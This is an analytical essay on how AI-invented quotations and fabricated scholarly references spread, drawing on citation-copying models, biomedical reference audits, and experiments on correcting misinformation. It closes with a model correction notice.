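The prediction that accidentally invented quotations are close to the speaker's known views is **supported** for editors and general readers, but not for the speakers themselves. The strongest evidence is that people caught the quotations by looking for their sources, with little sign that anyone first noticed an implausible opinion. The Times first asked Rosenbaum for a missing citation, Iris could not find the speech, and NRC could not find the quotations in the publications that Vandermeersch had cited.

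The people quoted were less easily satisfied. McIntyre accepted the ideas credited to him, but Shambaugh complained that he had not written the words. Swisher thought the invented version of her sounded stuffy, and Bell told NRC that the quotation attributed to her made her sound like an idiot. The Irish Times called it "superficially plausible but clearly inane".

Barrett's objection is the most informative. The lines invented for her concern emotions and young people's sense of truth, which suits her subject, but they treat emotions partly as reactions, the common view, which she rejects. A model that favors likely words will tend to make an unusual thinker sound like most people in the field. The prediction should therefore be narrowed to say that accidental inventions match the speaker's subject and general reputation but are least accurate where the speaker disagrees with most of the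 field.

No one has yet run the test proposed for this prediction, in which people who know a speaker try to pick the invented quotation from a pair. The speakers' own reactions cannot replace it, because they already knew the quotations were false when they judged them.

Drolsbach and colleagues rated 77 percent of AI-generated posts as having low believability, compared with 62 percent of other misleading posts. This seems to conflict with the prediction, but most of the AI-generated posts contained images or video, many were jokes or entertainment, and people probably requested much of the content. A reader can recognize a fake picture and still believe an ordinary fake quote attributed to a professor.

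### The cases that nobody caught

The main objection to all these verdicts is that they rest on quotations that somebody exposed, most before they could spread. Registers of AI errors have the same limitation. Press Gazette lists known cases and asks readers to send in any it has missed. Cyca asks about quotations that nobody tries to verify and sources who do not want to complain about a powerful newspaper.

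A small calculation shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that 80 percent of AI-made quotations fit the speaker well, and that people expose 5 percent of these but 25 percent of the ones that fit badly. The share of exposed quotations that fit well is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.25} \approx 0.44$$

A collection of exposed cases would suggest that fewer than half fit, when the true figure is four in five.

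The distortion affects different predictions in different directions. Exposed cases overstate how often people check and probably understate how plausible the inventions are. The sample is therefore biased against Prediction 5 and the part of Prediction 2 about checking, so the evidence for them is stronger than it looks. The distortion affects Predictions 3 and 4 most, because a quotation that an editor deletes the same evening has no time to spread, whatever its tone, or to show how long it would have lasted.

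Checking everything that one source has published removes part of the bias. NRC did this with the newsletter, and most of what it found had not been challenged before. After errors turned up in one AI-written article on the technology site CNET, its editors audited all 77 such articles and corrected 41. Both checks still began with a suspicion, so they show how errors accumulate in a bad source but don't measure how common errors are in the press.

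A fair sample would be chosen without regard to whether anyone suspected the quotations. De Groene Amsterdammer's *Verantwoording bij het onderzoek naar spookbronnen in wetenschappelijke artikelen* (2026) describes a similar investigation, in which the Dutch magazine and Utrecht University's Data School set out to find how often papers by Dutch researchers cite publications that do not exist. For quotations, researchers could draw a random sample from a fixed list of outlets over one month, then check each against the recording or document, or ask the speaker. Asking has worked before. An editor at The Local, a Toronto magazine, contacted people whom one freelance journalist had quoted in earlier articles, and they denied having spoken to her. One of those articles, from 2024, had remained published for about a year.

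The sample would have to be large. If one quotation in 200 is fabricated, researchers would need to check 4,000 to find about 20. If they checked 600 and found none, they could be fairly confident only that the rate was below 0.5 percent, by a standard rule that divides three by the number of checks.

Each fabrication would then need to be compared with two quotations of similar length from the same outlet and week, one genuine and one false one that a person had produced without AI. The first comparison would show whether being false makes a quotation spread further, and the second whether AI makes any difference. Researchers would record reposts, reprints and the time until someone publicly questioned each false quotation. If nobody had questioned one by the end of the study, they should record that it lasted at least that long, because leaving it out would bring back the original bias.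 They would also have to rely on outlets to admit which quotations came from a chatbot, since the four cases became clear only because somebody confessed.

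## How invented references spread through scholarly papers

Scholarly references provide a fairer sample than news quotations because every copy of a reference appears in a dated, public document, and software can look up its title in an index. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, argue that science is probably the easiest field in which to catch language models' inventions, and that these inventions are likely to be more common in journalism.

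### Copied misprints

Researchers were studying how scholars copy references long before chatbots existed. By late 2002, a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had 4,301 citations. Of these, 196 gave the wrong volume, page number or year, but there were only 45 different errors, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Simkin and Roychowdhury argued in *Read before you cite!* that most of the people who made these errors must have copied the reference, misprint included, from another paper's reference list.

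They put the chance of two people accidentally making the same one-digit error in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000. That is too low, because a four-digit number has only 36 possible one-digit errors (nine wrong digits in each of four positions). But even at 1 in 36, chance alone would produce about five copies of any particular error among 196 misprints, not 78. The conclusion holds, though a few of the repeated errors may be coincidences.

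Of the 196 authors who printed an error, 151 repeated one that was already in circulation. Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that the other 45 had gone back to the original, which would mean that 23 percent (45/196) consulted it. This is an upper bound, because some of the 45 probably copied a reference and added a new misprint.

To allow for this, they modeled the process much as the urn model treats quotations on blogs. Each new author finds the reference in an existing paper, consults the original with probability *R*, and otherwise copies the reference as it stands. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability *M*. The share of citations with a misprint, *t*, then settles where

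$$t = M + (1-M)(1-R)\,t$$

For the Kosterlitz and Thouless paper, *M* is 45/4,301 and *t* is 196/4,301, so *R* is about 0.22. But a paper's earliest citations are usually correct, and adjusting for this lowers the estimate to 0.17. In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) extended the analysis to twelve well-known physics papers, and their simulations gave values of *R* between 0.10 and 0.49. They concluded that scientists copy about 70 to 90 percent of citations from other papers' reference lists.

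The usual objection is that people who copy a reference may still have read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that, before the internet, copying a reference took as much work as writing it out from the original, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. They later conceded that they could not prove this. Their reply is weaker now that a researcher can read a paper on screen and paste its reference from somewhere else. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers for *GhostCite*, and 41.5 percent admitted to pasting ready-made reference entries without checking them, though this does not show whether they had read the papers.

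The objection matters less here than it does for judging scientists' reading habits. Simkin and Roychowdhury counted anyone who had consulted a trusted source, such as the original or a well-kept database, as a "reader". They were therefore estimating how many authors checked the reference, which is what matters for the spread of false ones.

Another weakness is that misprints are rare, so the method works only for very famous papers, which people may cite out of habit. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, also by Simkin and Roychowdhury, describes an earlier count by Broadus that found less copying. Of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and a paper whose title the book had got wrong, only 23 percent repeated the error. Simkin and Roychowdhury suggested that many of the others had copied both references from a third source with the correct title. That could be true, but they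 had no evidence for it.

### How many references are invented

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University audited biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited at least one paper that did not exist, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

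PubMed is a large index of biomedical research, and each paper in it has an identification number. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the audit worked:

1. Software collected the references in 2.5 million papers and looked up the record for each PubMed identifier.
2. It compared the title and other details in that record with those in the reference.
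3. Filters removed mismatches that were probably harmless. Topaz and colleagues used AI to tell inventions from formatting differences such as informally abbreviated titles.
4. The software searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed a reference as an error if the work existed under another identifier, and as fabricated if no database had it.

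The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In one paper about a urinary surgery technique, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. All 18 were on the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists.

Topaz and colleagues estimated the system's precision at 91 percent, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged were probably not invented. If these false alarms were spread evenly across the papers, there were about 1.5 per 10,000 papers. That is a small share of the 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers the audit found in early 2026, but it could be more than a third of the 4 per 10,000 it found in 2023. The real increase may therefore be steeper than the published one.

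The audit probably missed many more invented references than it flagged in error. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the audit covered only open-access papers, skipped references without a PubMed identifier, and did not estimate how many fabrications it missed. Skipping references without an identifier is the most serious limit, because a nonexistent paper has no identifier of its own, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried a wrong one.

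Zhao and colleagues searched by title instead, so they could also check references without identifiers. Among 111 million references, they compared the share they could not match before chatbots became common, which reflects ordinary errors, with the share afterward. In biomedical papers from the same archive that Topaz's team used, the excess was 0.27 percent of references in August 2025, or about one in 370. Topaz's figures work out to about one in 7,700 in late 2025. The identifier rule probably explains much of this twentyfold gap, but Zhao and colleagues' figure would also include real works with badly garbled titles. Across four collections of papers, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

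Automatic matching needs careful follow-up. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references in papers on AI and computer security, but 16 people spent about a month checking them and found only 739 invalid. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, started with 464 candidates and confirmed 30. Software also misses fabricated references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) rechecked 50 surveys of AI research and found 13, nine of them in papers from which the audit's first version had failed to extract any citations.

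None of this proves that chatbots caused the increase. Topaz and colleagues also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. Two authors wrote 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. But the sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first chatbots would have been reaching journals. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44).

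### One invention in many papers

An invented reference can spread when authors copy it from each other, take it from a shared source, or get it separately from chatbots. The best-known case from before chatbots involved a shared source. The publisher Elsevier had made up a paper called "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer and others, to show authors how to format a reference. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) reports that nearly 400 papers cited it. Nearly 90 percent were conference papers, but about 40 came from established journals. Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of management who investigated, thought that some authors had written over a template and forgotten to delete the example, which would mean they had not copied the reference from each other.

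The most thoroughly studied recent case is harder to explain. Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, describes a manuscript submitted to a journal he edits. It credited him with a 2021 article, "Education governance and datafication", that he had never written. When he searched for the title, he found another version of the reference, with a different year and journal, credited to him and a colleague, Nelli Piattoeva. He does research on both subjects in the title and has written with Piattoeva.

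One version of an invented reference had 43 citations on Google Scholar when the librarian Aaron Tay looked into it. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) found that some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. He thinks people may have started the error by confusing two real papers, but he warns that the citing papers came from very poor sources and their dates may be wrong.

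A later study of 137 papers, summarized in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, found duplicates in nearly 30 percent of cases and concluded that the versions predictably recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords. People who copy a reference rarely change its journal and authors, so the many differing versions were probably invented separately.

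The duplicates may not be copies either. In the same study, a chatbot wrote ten essays on the subject, and one of the references it invented exactly matched the most common version. The chatbot may have found it through a web search. But Simkin and Roychowdhury's reasoning that identical misprints imply copying relies on people's slips varying, and models trained on similar text tend to make similar guesses. If a model can produce the same false reference twice without seeing it, their reasoning fails for AI-made references.

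Names show the same tendency. 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports on a study of invented experts such as "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen", who appear as co-authors, volcano experts and astronauts in hundreds of separately produced documents. When invented references name real scholars, those scholars tend to be prominent. Zhao and colleagues found that they had 68.8 percent more publications than the authors in comparable genuine references. This resembles Churchillian Drift, but it doesn't depend on people forgetting who wrote the work.

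Models seem to invent the same complete reference less often than they invent the same name. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that when at least three models suggested the same reference, it was real 95.6 percent of the time. The study of 26 models also found that they mostly made up different references. Independent invention is therefore a likely explanation mainly for short, generic titles credited to a specialist in the subject, such as the one Williamson found.

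Xu and colleagues found stronger evidence of copying. One reference with a wrong title appeared in 16 of the papers they examined and had 220 citations on Google Scholar. In another case, they traced how an error passed from one paper to another. But a reference with a wrong title may still refer to a real work.

No audit has counted how often authors copy an invented reference from one another. Zhao and colleagues found that references to untraceable works that other papers also cite have become much more common since 2024, but their figure does not distinguish copied references from ones invented more than once. Their main estimate also misses some invented works that several papers cite, because they treated a work as real if Google Scholar consistently showed that many citations.

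Google Scholar makes this possible by creating an entry for a work even when it finds the work only in reference lists. Han, Manoharan and colleagues point out in *When Citations Lead Nowhere* that a researcher who searches for the title may take that entry as proof that the work exists. Chatbots can make a similar mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the Williamson reference, it said that the paper was real and pointed him to a page that merely cited it. The same loop of false confirmation might occur with quotations.

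### Do people return to the source?

Prediction 2 is that people copy an invented quotation in nearly the same wording, cut it to a short extract and seldom check it. The evidence from references supports the part about checking. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that about four in five citing authors did not consult even a trusted database. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 76.7 percent of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints, drafts posted before peer review, into journals and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions. According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), publishers had not corrected or taken any other action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers in Topaz's audit.

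References also support the claim about wording, at least when people do the copying. For the twelve physics papers, only 0.7 to 4.5 percent of citations contained new misprints, while 11 percent of copies of the Facebook health care post contained new edits. The physics figures count only errors in volume, page and year, not misspelled names or titles. References cannot show whether people shorten quotations.

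*Stochastic modeling of citation slips* describes a very small count by Hoerman and Nowicke, which is the closest evidence on quotations in scholarly writing. They found seven papers that quoted a passage by Ortega and also cited Cole and Cole, who had misquoted it. Six of the seven repeated all of Cole and Cole's changes, apparently because their authors had copied the quotation without opening Ortega's book.

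Ordinary readers might question quotations more often than scholars question references, for two reasons. Scholars have to supply references, and a long list makes a paper look well researched, so they have a motive to copy references to works they have not read, whereas nobody has to post a quotation. A false quotation can also sound wrong, as the one credited to Martin Luther King did to McArdle, while a wrong page number gives a reader no reason for suspicion.

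Other differences point the opposite way. Scholars have professional norms and indexes that show in seconds whether a paper exists, but there is no such index of everything a politician has said. In the four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied, senior authors whose papers had invented references were also less experienced, having published 27 to 73 percent fewer earlier papers than comparable authors. Most people who share a quotation know less about the speaker than even a new researcher knows about the field.

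Researchers could apply the misprint method to quotations to estimate what share of people check them against the recording. They would collect every misquotation of one well-known line and divide the number of different errors by the total number of misquotations. The result would be an approximate upper bound on that share, but only if the errors came from copying. Writers who used Obama's prepared text in 2008 all had the same wrong words without copying one another, just as authors who left Elsevier's example in their papers all had the same nonexistent reference.

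## Which corrections change what people believe

Few readers check a quotation against a recording, so most learn that it is false only if somebody tells them. Psychologists have tested such corrections since the 1980s and usually find that they lower belief in a false claim but don't remove all of its influence.

### The warehouse fire

In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the experiments that gave the continued influence effect its name. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) describe the first of them in *I know It's false*. American students read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire that may have begun with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that the closet had held carelessly stored flammable materials, and later read that it had been empty. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally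 well, but the first group still used the materials to explain the fire.

In one of two similar experiments reported in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993), 61 students answered questions about a fire, such as what could have caused the explosions. Students who had read about paint and gas at the site, and no correction, gave an average of 3.88 answers blaming those materials. Those who had also read a correction gave 3.40, although 80 percent of them could recall it. Another group read that a store across the street sold the same paint and gas. Most of them remembered this too, but they gave only 1.13 such answers. The materials kept their influence because they explained the fire, not just because students had them in mind.

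In the other experiment, 81 students read one of four versions. Some learned that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags, which pointed to arson.

| What the students read | Answers blaming the materials | Direct mentions of the materials |
|---|---|---|
| Materials in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Materials, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Materials, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
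| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

If the last row shows how often people would blame such materials without having read about them, the false message added 2.22 answers. The plain denial removed 0.18 of these, or 8 percent. The denial that also gave another cause removed 1.72, or 77 percent. But students given another cause still mentioned the materials nearly as often as the other two groups that had read about them.

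Laurent and colleagues repeated the 1994 experiment online with 44 French speakers and found the same effect, though a sample that small can reliably detect only a large one. They also discuss an earlier online version by Connor Desai and Reimers, in which the corrected group and the control group mentioned the paint and gas equally often. The control group had read a denial that named both materials, so they may have got the idea from the denial.

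### Why a corrected claim keeps its influence

In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) describe the two main explanations. One is that people fail to update the story. A reader who learns that the closet was empty still knows that there was a fire but no longer has a cause for it, and may prefer a complete but partly false story to an incomplete one. The other is that people fail to retrieve the correction. They have both the claim and the correction in memory, but the claim comes to mind automatically because it is familiar, while remembering that it was false takes effort.

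The arson result favors the first explanation. Students who read about arson as well as the denial relied on the false claim much less than students who read only the denial, even though fewer of them could recall the denial when asked (75 percent versus 95 percent). The retrieval explanation better accounts for why corrections weaken over time. Prike and colleagues found that a correction reduced reliance on a false claim by 0.89 standard deviations in people tested immediately, but by only 0.39 in people tested a week later.

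Some people may also keep relying on a false claim because they don't believe the correction. Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, found that people who doubted a correction relied more on the original claim. But the claim still had a substantial influence even when the correction came from a source that readers rated as highly credible, so disbelief is only part of the reason.

### How much corrections achieve

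Researchers usually express these effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group 1} - \text{average of group 2}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If a correction has an effect size (*d*) of 0.39, about 65 percent of the people who read it believe the claim less than the average person who didn't read it.

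Meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments, disagree about how much corrections change beliefs. Walter and Murphy, in *How to Unring the Bell*, found a moderate effect, which was weaker for politics than for health and weaker for real claims than for claims invented for an experiment. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, analyzed 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that the influence remaining after correction was small and barely distinguishable from zero.

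In a 2023 meta-analysis, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín reached what seemed a much more pessimistic conclusion, that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful (*d* = 0.11). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this figure pooled two different effects, counting the amount that corrections lowered belief as positive and the false belief that remained as negative.

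Suppose that people who never saw the false quotation about learning to swim put the chance that Mayor Pratt said it at 20 percent. People who read it in a newspaper say 60 percent, and those who then read a correction say 40. The correction lowered belief by 20 points but left it 20 points higher than among people who never saw the quotation. Averaging these two differences, −20 and +20, gives zero, even though the correction removed half of the increase in belief that the quotation caused.

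In *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons (2025) used the published data to separate the two effects. The table shows the correlations from the older reviews converted to *d*.

| Review | Belief removed by corrections (*d*) | Influence remaining (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and others, 2017 | 1.14 to 1.33 | |
| Walter and Murphy | about 0.75 | |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | | about 0.10 |
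| Chan and Albarracín's own figure, science only | 0.39 | |
| Simmons, same data | 0.48 | 0.39 |

Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the pooled figure in a published reply. They wrote that only 28 percent of the experiments had measured both effects, so pooling let them use the most data, and that they had never claimed corrections have no effect. Their measure shows whether corrections outweigh the influence that remains. The critics are right to separate the effects when the question is whether corrections lower belief.

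Chan and Albarracin found that experiments with ineffective corrections seemed to be underrepresented, perhaps because researchers do not publish them, so the true effect may be below 0.39. Simmons warns against citing any of these averages, his own included, because the experiments differ so much. Corrections usually help but seldom remove the false claim's influence entirely, and no single figure will predict how well correcting a quotation will work.

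### The feared backfire

For several years many people believed that corrections often strengthened the false beliefs they were meant to correct. The idea came from five experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran with students in 2005 and 2006. Participants read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some of the articles included a correction. In two of the five, the correction strengthened belief in the claim among the people most inclined to accept it. In one of these, conservatives who read the correction became more convinced that weapons of mass destruction had turned up in Iraq.

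*Processing political misinformation* notes that this backfire effect had disappeared when Nyhan and Reifler tested the Iraq claim again in 2006. Other researchers later looked for the effect across many more experiments and did not find it. Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, calls such effects "extremely rare in practice". Working with the researchers who had failed to replicate their result, he and Reifler found that correcting a claim by Donald Trump about crime made his supporters' beliefs more accurate too.

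Nyhan thinks false beliefs persist mainly because corrections wear off and do not reach the people who need them. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3 percent of the people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Corrections of false quotations have the same problem, since people who saw the quotation may never see the correction.

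### Repeating the false words

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, whether or not it is true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. A correction has to mention the false claim, so researchers worried that corrections would make false claims more familiar and therefore more believable.

The best-known evidence that corrections can backfire came from a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. After half an hour, readers misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* describes this as the only clear demonstration of the effect, and it comes from an unpublished manuscript. It still led to widespread advice to avoid repeating a false claim when correcting it. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports an attempt to reproduce a later vaccine study that had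 also found a backfire. The researchers added a version that listed only the myths, which should have been especially likely to backfire, but they found no such effect.

Prike and colleagues tested the hardest case, in which people read a denial of something they had never heard. In one story, a football club leaves out its star player, and the chairman says a failed drug test was not the reason. Across three experiments with 1,156 people, such denials generally did not increase belief in the false explanation. In the second experiment they reduced it at first but made no difference after a week.

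The exception came when people distrusted the denial. In one story, a city spokesperson denied that a sports arena had caused a budget deficit, and some participants wrote that the arena was therefore probably to blame. In the two stories that drew the most suspicion, people who read the denial relied more on the false explanation in their written answers, but not in their ratings. An unexpected denial from a mayor's office could have the same effect on readers who dislike the mayor and had never heard the quotation being denied.

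If readers have already seen the quotation, repeating it in the correction probably helps. Prike and colleagues cite experiments in which corrections worked better when they restated the false claim, perhaps because readers could see what had changed. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* supports the same conclusion. But Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when people had met the false claim several times before the correction.

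A false quotation should appear once in its correction, next to the statement that it is false. A headline such as "Mayor denies telling drivers to 'learn to swim'" does this, but a headline that gives only the quotation repeats it without the denial to everyone who reads no further. The order of the parts matters less. The commonly recommended "truth sandwich" states the truth, then the false claim, then the truth again. In two experiments with 1,046 people, *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* found it no better than giving the false claim first and the facts afterward. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion from four experiments.

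### Explaining the error and replacing it

The warehouse experiments suggest that a correction should offer another explanation in place of the one it removes. The review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* gives the same advice and adds that false claims may be harder to dislodge once people have come up with their own explanations for them. A reader who has spent a day arguing about why Pratt insulted drivers may need more than a denial to stop believing that he did.

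One question a false quotation leaves open is how the words came to be in the newspaper, since readers know that newspapers don't usually make up quotations. A correction can answer it with an explanation such as "The reporter mistook an AI tool's summary for a transcript." The evidence that this helps is indirect. *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which it made no difference whether a correction called the false claim an accident or a deliberate deception. But a one-word label is less informative than an account of what happened, so the result doesn't settle whether such an account helps.

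The other gap is what the speaker really said. Printing the genuine words is not enough if the false remark also explained an event. In the warehouse experiment, arson worked as a replacement because it explained the fire as well as the materials had. If the false remark seemed to explain why three council members walked out, the correction needs to say why they left, along with giving Pratt's actual sentence about waiting for the engineers. If the false remark explained nothing, as with a pleasant line in an obituary, there is less of a gap to fill, and a plain denial may be enough.

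### Who makes the correction

Ecker and Antonio varied how trustworthy and how expert the person making a correction seemed. Only trustworthiness mattered, and corrections from untrustworthy people had no effect. They were following up an experiment by Guillory and Geraci in which people read about a politician who appeared to take a bribe. A denial from the politician or his campaign manager worked no better than one from a rival's wife, although the politician had been present and she had not. Readers trusted all of them about equally. In another of Guillory and Geraci's studies, people who suspected that a correction was a cover-up relied more on the original claim.

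Expertise may matter more when the claim is technical. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* found that people believed a correction of a scientific claim more when its source seemed expert and honest. Corrections also worked better when labeled "fact-check" than when presented as one side of a scientific disagreement. By analogy, "This quotation is false" should work better than "The mayor disputes this quotation".

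Corrections also work better when they come from whoever made the mistake, according to Walter and Tukachinsky. The finding comes from comparing different studies, which may have differed in other ways. It makes sense, though, because a newspaper has no obvious reason to admit falsely that it printed an invented quotation.

### Discrediting the source

Ecker and colleagues also tested whether it helps to attack the source of a false claim. They gave 292 people fictional news articles, including one in which a researcher recommended a blood pressure drug for menopause. In some versions a gynecologist said the claim was false, in others that the drug's maker had paid the researcher, and in others both. Mentioning the payment reduced reliance on the claim, but less than saying the claim was false, and doing both worked best. In a second experiment, pointing out a source's poor track record worked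 less well when the source was a media outlet than when it was a person.

Saying that a chatbot produced the quotation also attacks its source. It accuses the source of being unreliable, which may be a weaker accusation than having a motive to lie. Ecker and colleagues describe a study in which people believed a scientist's claims less after reading about a conflict of interest or past data fabrication, but not after reading that the scientist was sloppy. This finding may not apply to chatbots, since readers who already know that chatbots make things up might discount the quotation more readily. A correction should still include the denial along with the statement that an AI tool wrote the quotation.

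### "I never said that"

A misquoted speaker is poorly placed to correct the record. The speaker knows best what they said, but Guillory and Geraci's result suggests that this knowledge does not make a denial more convincing unless people also trust the person making it. People have reason to doubt the speaker, who gains from being believed, and a denial is hard to prove without a complete recording of the occasion.

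People who did say something embarrassing can make the same denial. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people get from dismissing real evidence as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) gives the example of Jim Fouts, an American mayor who called recordings of his derogatory comments "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them.

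Five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults measured the effect. Participants read, or sometimes watched, a real report of one of four politicians saying something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some then read that the politician had dismissed the story as misinformation, while others read no response. The politician stressed in one version of the dismissal that nobody can know what is true any more, and in another blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

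In *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, Mark Williamson found that politicians won more support by claiming "fake news" than by staying silent or apologizing. The claim worked with voters of both parties, but less well when there was video of the remark. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the gain in support. The politicians were no longer in office, so an active politician's supporters might react more strongly.

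These false denials also harm people who are telling the truth. Suppose that speakers deny 90 percent of the false quotations attributed to them and 30 percent of the genuine ones. A denial is then three times as likely if the quotation is false, so a reader who was undecided should put the chance that it is false at 75 percent. If speakers start to deny 60 percent of their genuine quotations, the same denial should move the reader only to 60 percent:

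$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.3} = 0.75 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.9}{0.9+0.6} = 0.60$$

The more often politicians disown real remarks, the more an honest denial needs independent support. A recording, or a checker with no stake in the outcome, then matters more than how strongly the speaker protests. Newspapers can make false denials less convincing by publishing their own recordings of genuine quotations.

### What happens to the speaker's reputation

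A reader can accept that Pratt never told anyone to learn to swim and still like Pratt less. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) found in three experiments that negative information about politicians continued to affect people's attitudes after a correction had convinced them it was false, even when the correction followed immediately. She concluded that this lingering effect can arise automatically or through deliberate reasoning. A reader might still feel irritated at Pratt, or decide that a mayor who attracts such stories must have done something to deserve them.

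It is unclear how general this effect is. Ecker and Antonio cite Thorson's study as evidence that false allegations keep their influence, but they point to a later study by Ecker and Rodricks as a reason to doubt this. An insult like the one credited to Pratt might also affect readers differently from an accusation of wrongdoing, because it offends them directly.

In three experiments by Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2013), people read something good about a politician and then learned that it was false. They punished the politician instead of keeping some of their improved opinion. If quotations work the same way, exposing an invented quotation that makes someone sound wise could hurt that person, even if they had nothing to do with it. When the supposed speaker wasn't involved, the correction should say so.

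### Warnings about deepfakes

A deepfake, a realistic AI-made video or recording of a person, can make a speaker appear to say an invented quotation. Schiff and colleagues review earlier experiments, some of which found deepfakes no more credible or persuasive than false text, while others found that video changed beliefs somewhat more. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick concluded in 2020 that deepfakes may not always fool viewers but can leave them uncertain about what is true.

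General warnings can add to that uncertainty. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, who found that warning people about deepfakes made them distrust real political videos. The liar's dividend should be largest when people distrust real videos. A warning attached to one fake avoids that problem because it casts no doubt on other videos, but it probably would not remove all of the fake's influence. Thorson's participants received their corrections immediately, which is about as close to a label as a written correction can get, and the false information still affected their attitudes.

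### What a correction notice should contain

The newspaper that misquoted Pratt might print this:

> **Correction.** This article falsely quoted Mayor Pratt as saying, "Anyone who wants that bridge open can learn to swim." Pratt did not say this. We have checked the full recording of the 3 March meeting, which is linked here. Pratt said, "The bridge stays closed until the engineers tell me it is safe." Our reporter used an AI tool to summarize the meeting and mistook part of the summary for a quotation.

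Researchers have tested most of these parts, but on false claims about events, health or politics, so applying them to quotations requires some inference.

| Part of the notice | What experiments support | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Says plainly that the quotation is false | Corrections usually lower belief, and the label "fact-check" helps | That "false" works better than "disputed" for quotations |
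| Repeats the false words once, beside the denial | Repetition inside a correction generally does not backfire and may help | That this holds for a memorable line |
| Gives the real words | Another cause for an event greatly reduces reliance on the false one | That real words can replace invented ones |
| Says how the error arose | Corrections that fit into a coherent story work better | That an account of the reporter's mistake makes the notice more convincing |
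| Comes from the newspaper and links to the recording | Trustworthy correctors work better, and video weakens false denials | That a link persuades readers who do not open it |
| Names the AI tool as the source | Discrediting a person or outlet adds to a correction | That the same is true of a chatbot |

The Times editors' note about Poilievre contained several of these parts. Repeating the correction could also help. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that simple reminders made the effects of corrections last significantly longer. Reminders may matter especially for quotations invented by AI. Prike and colleagues found that after a week, people relied more on a false explanation even if they had never read it, perhaps because it was plausible and they had forgotten the details of the story. Quotations that AI invents by accident usually sound like the speaker,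 so readers who have forgotten the correction may likewise fall back on them.

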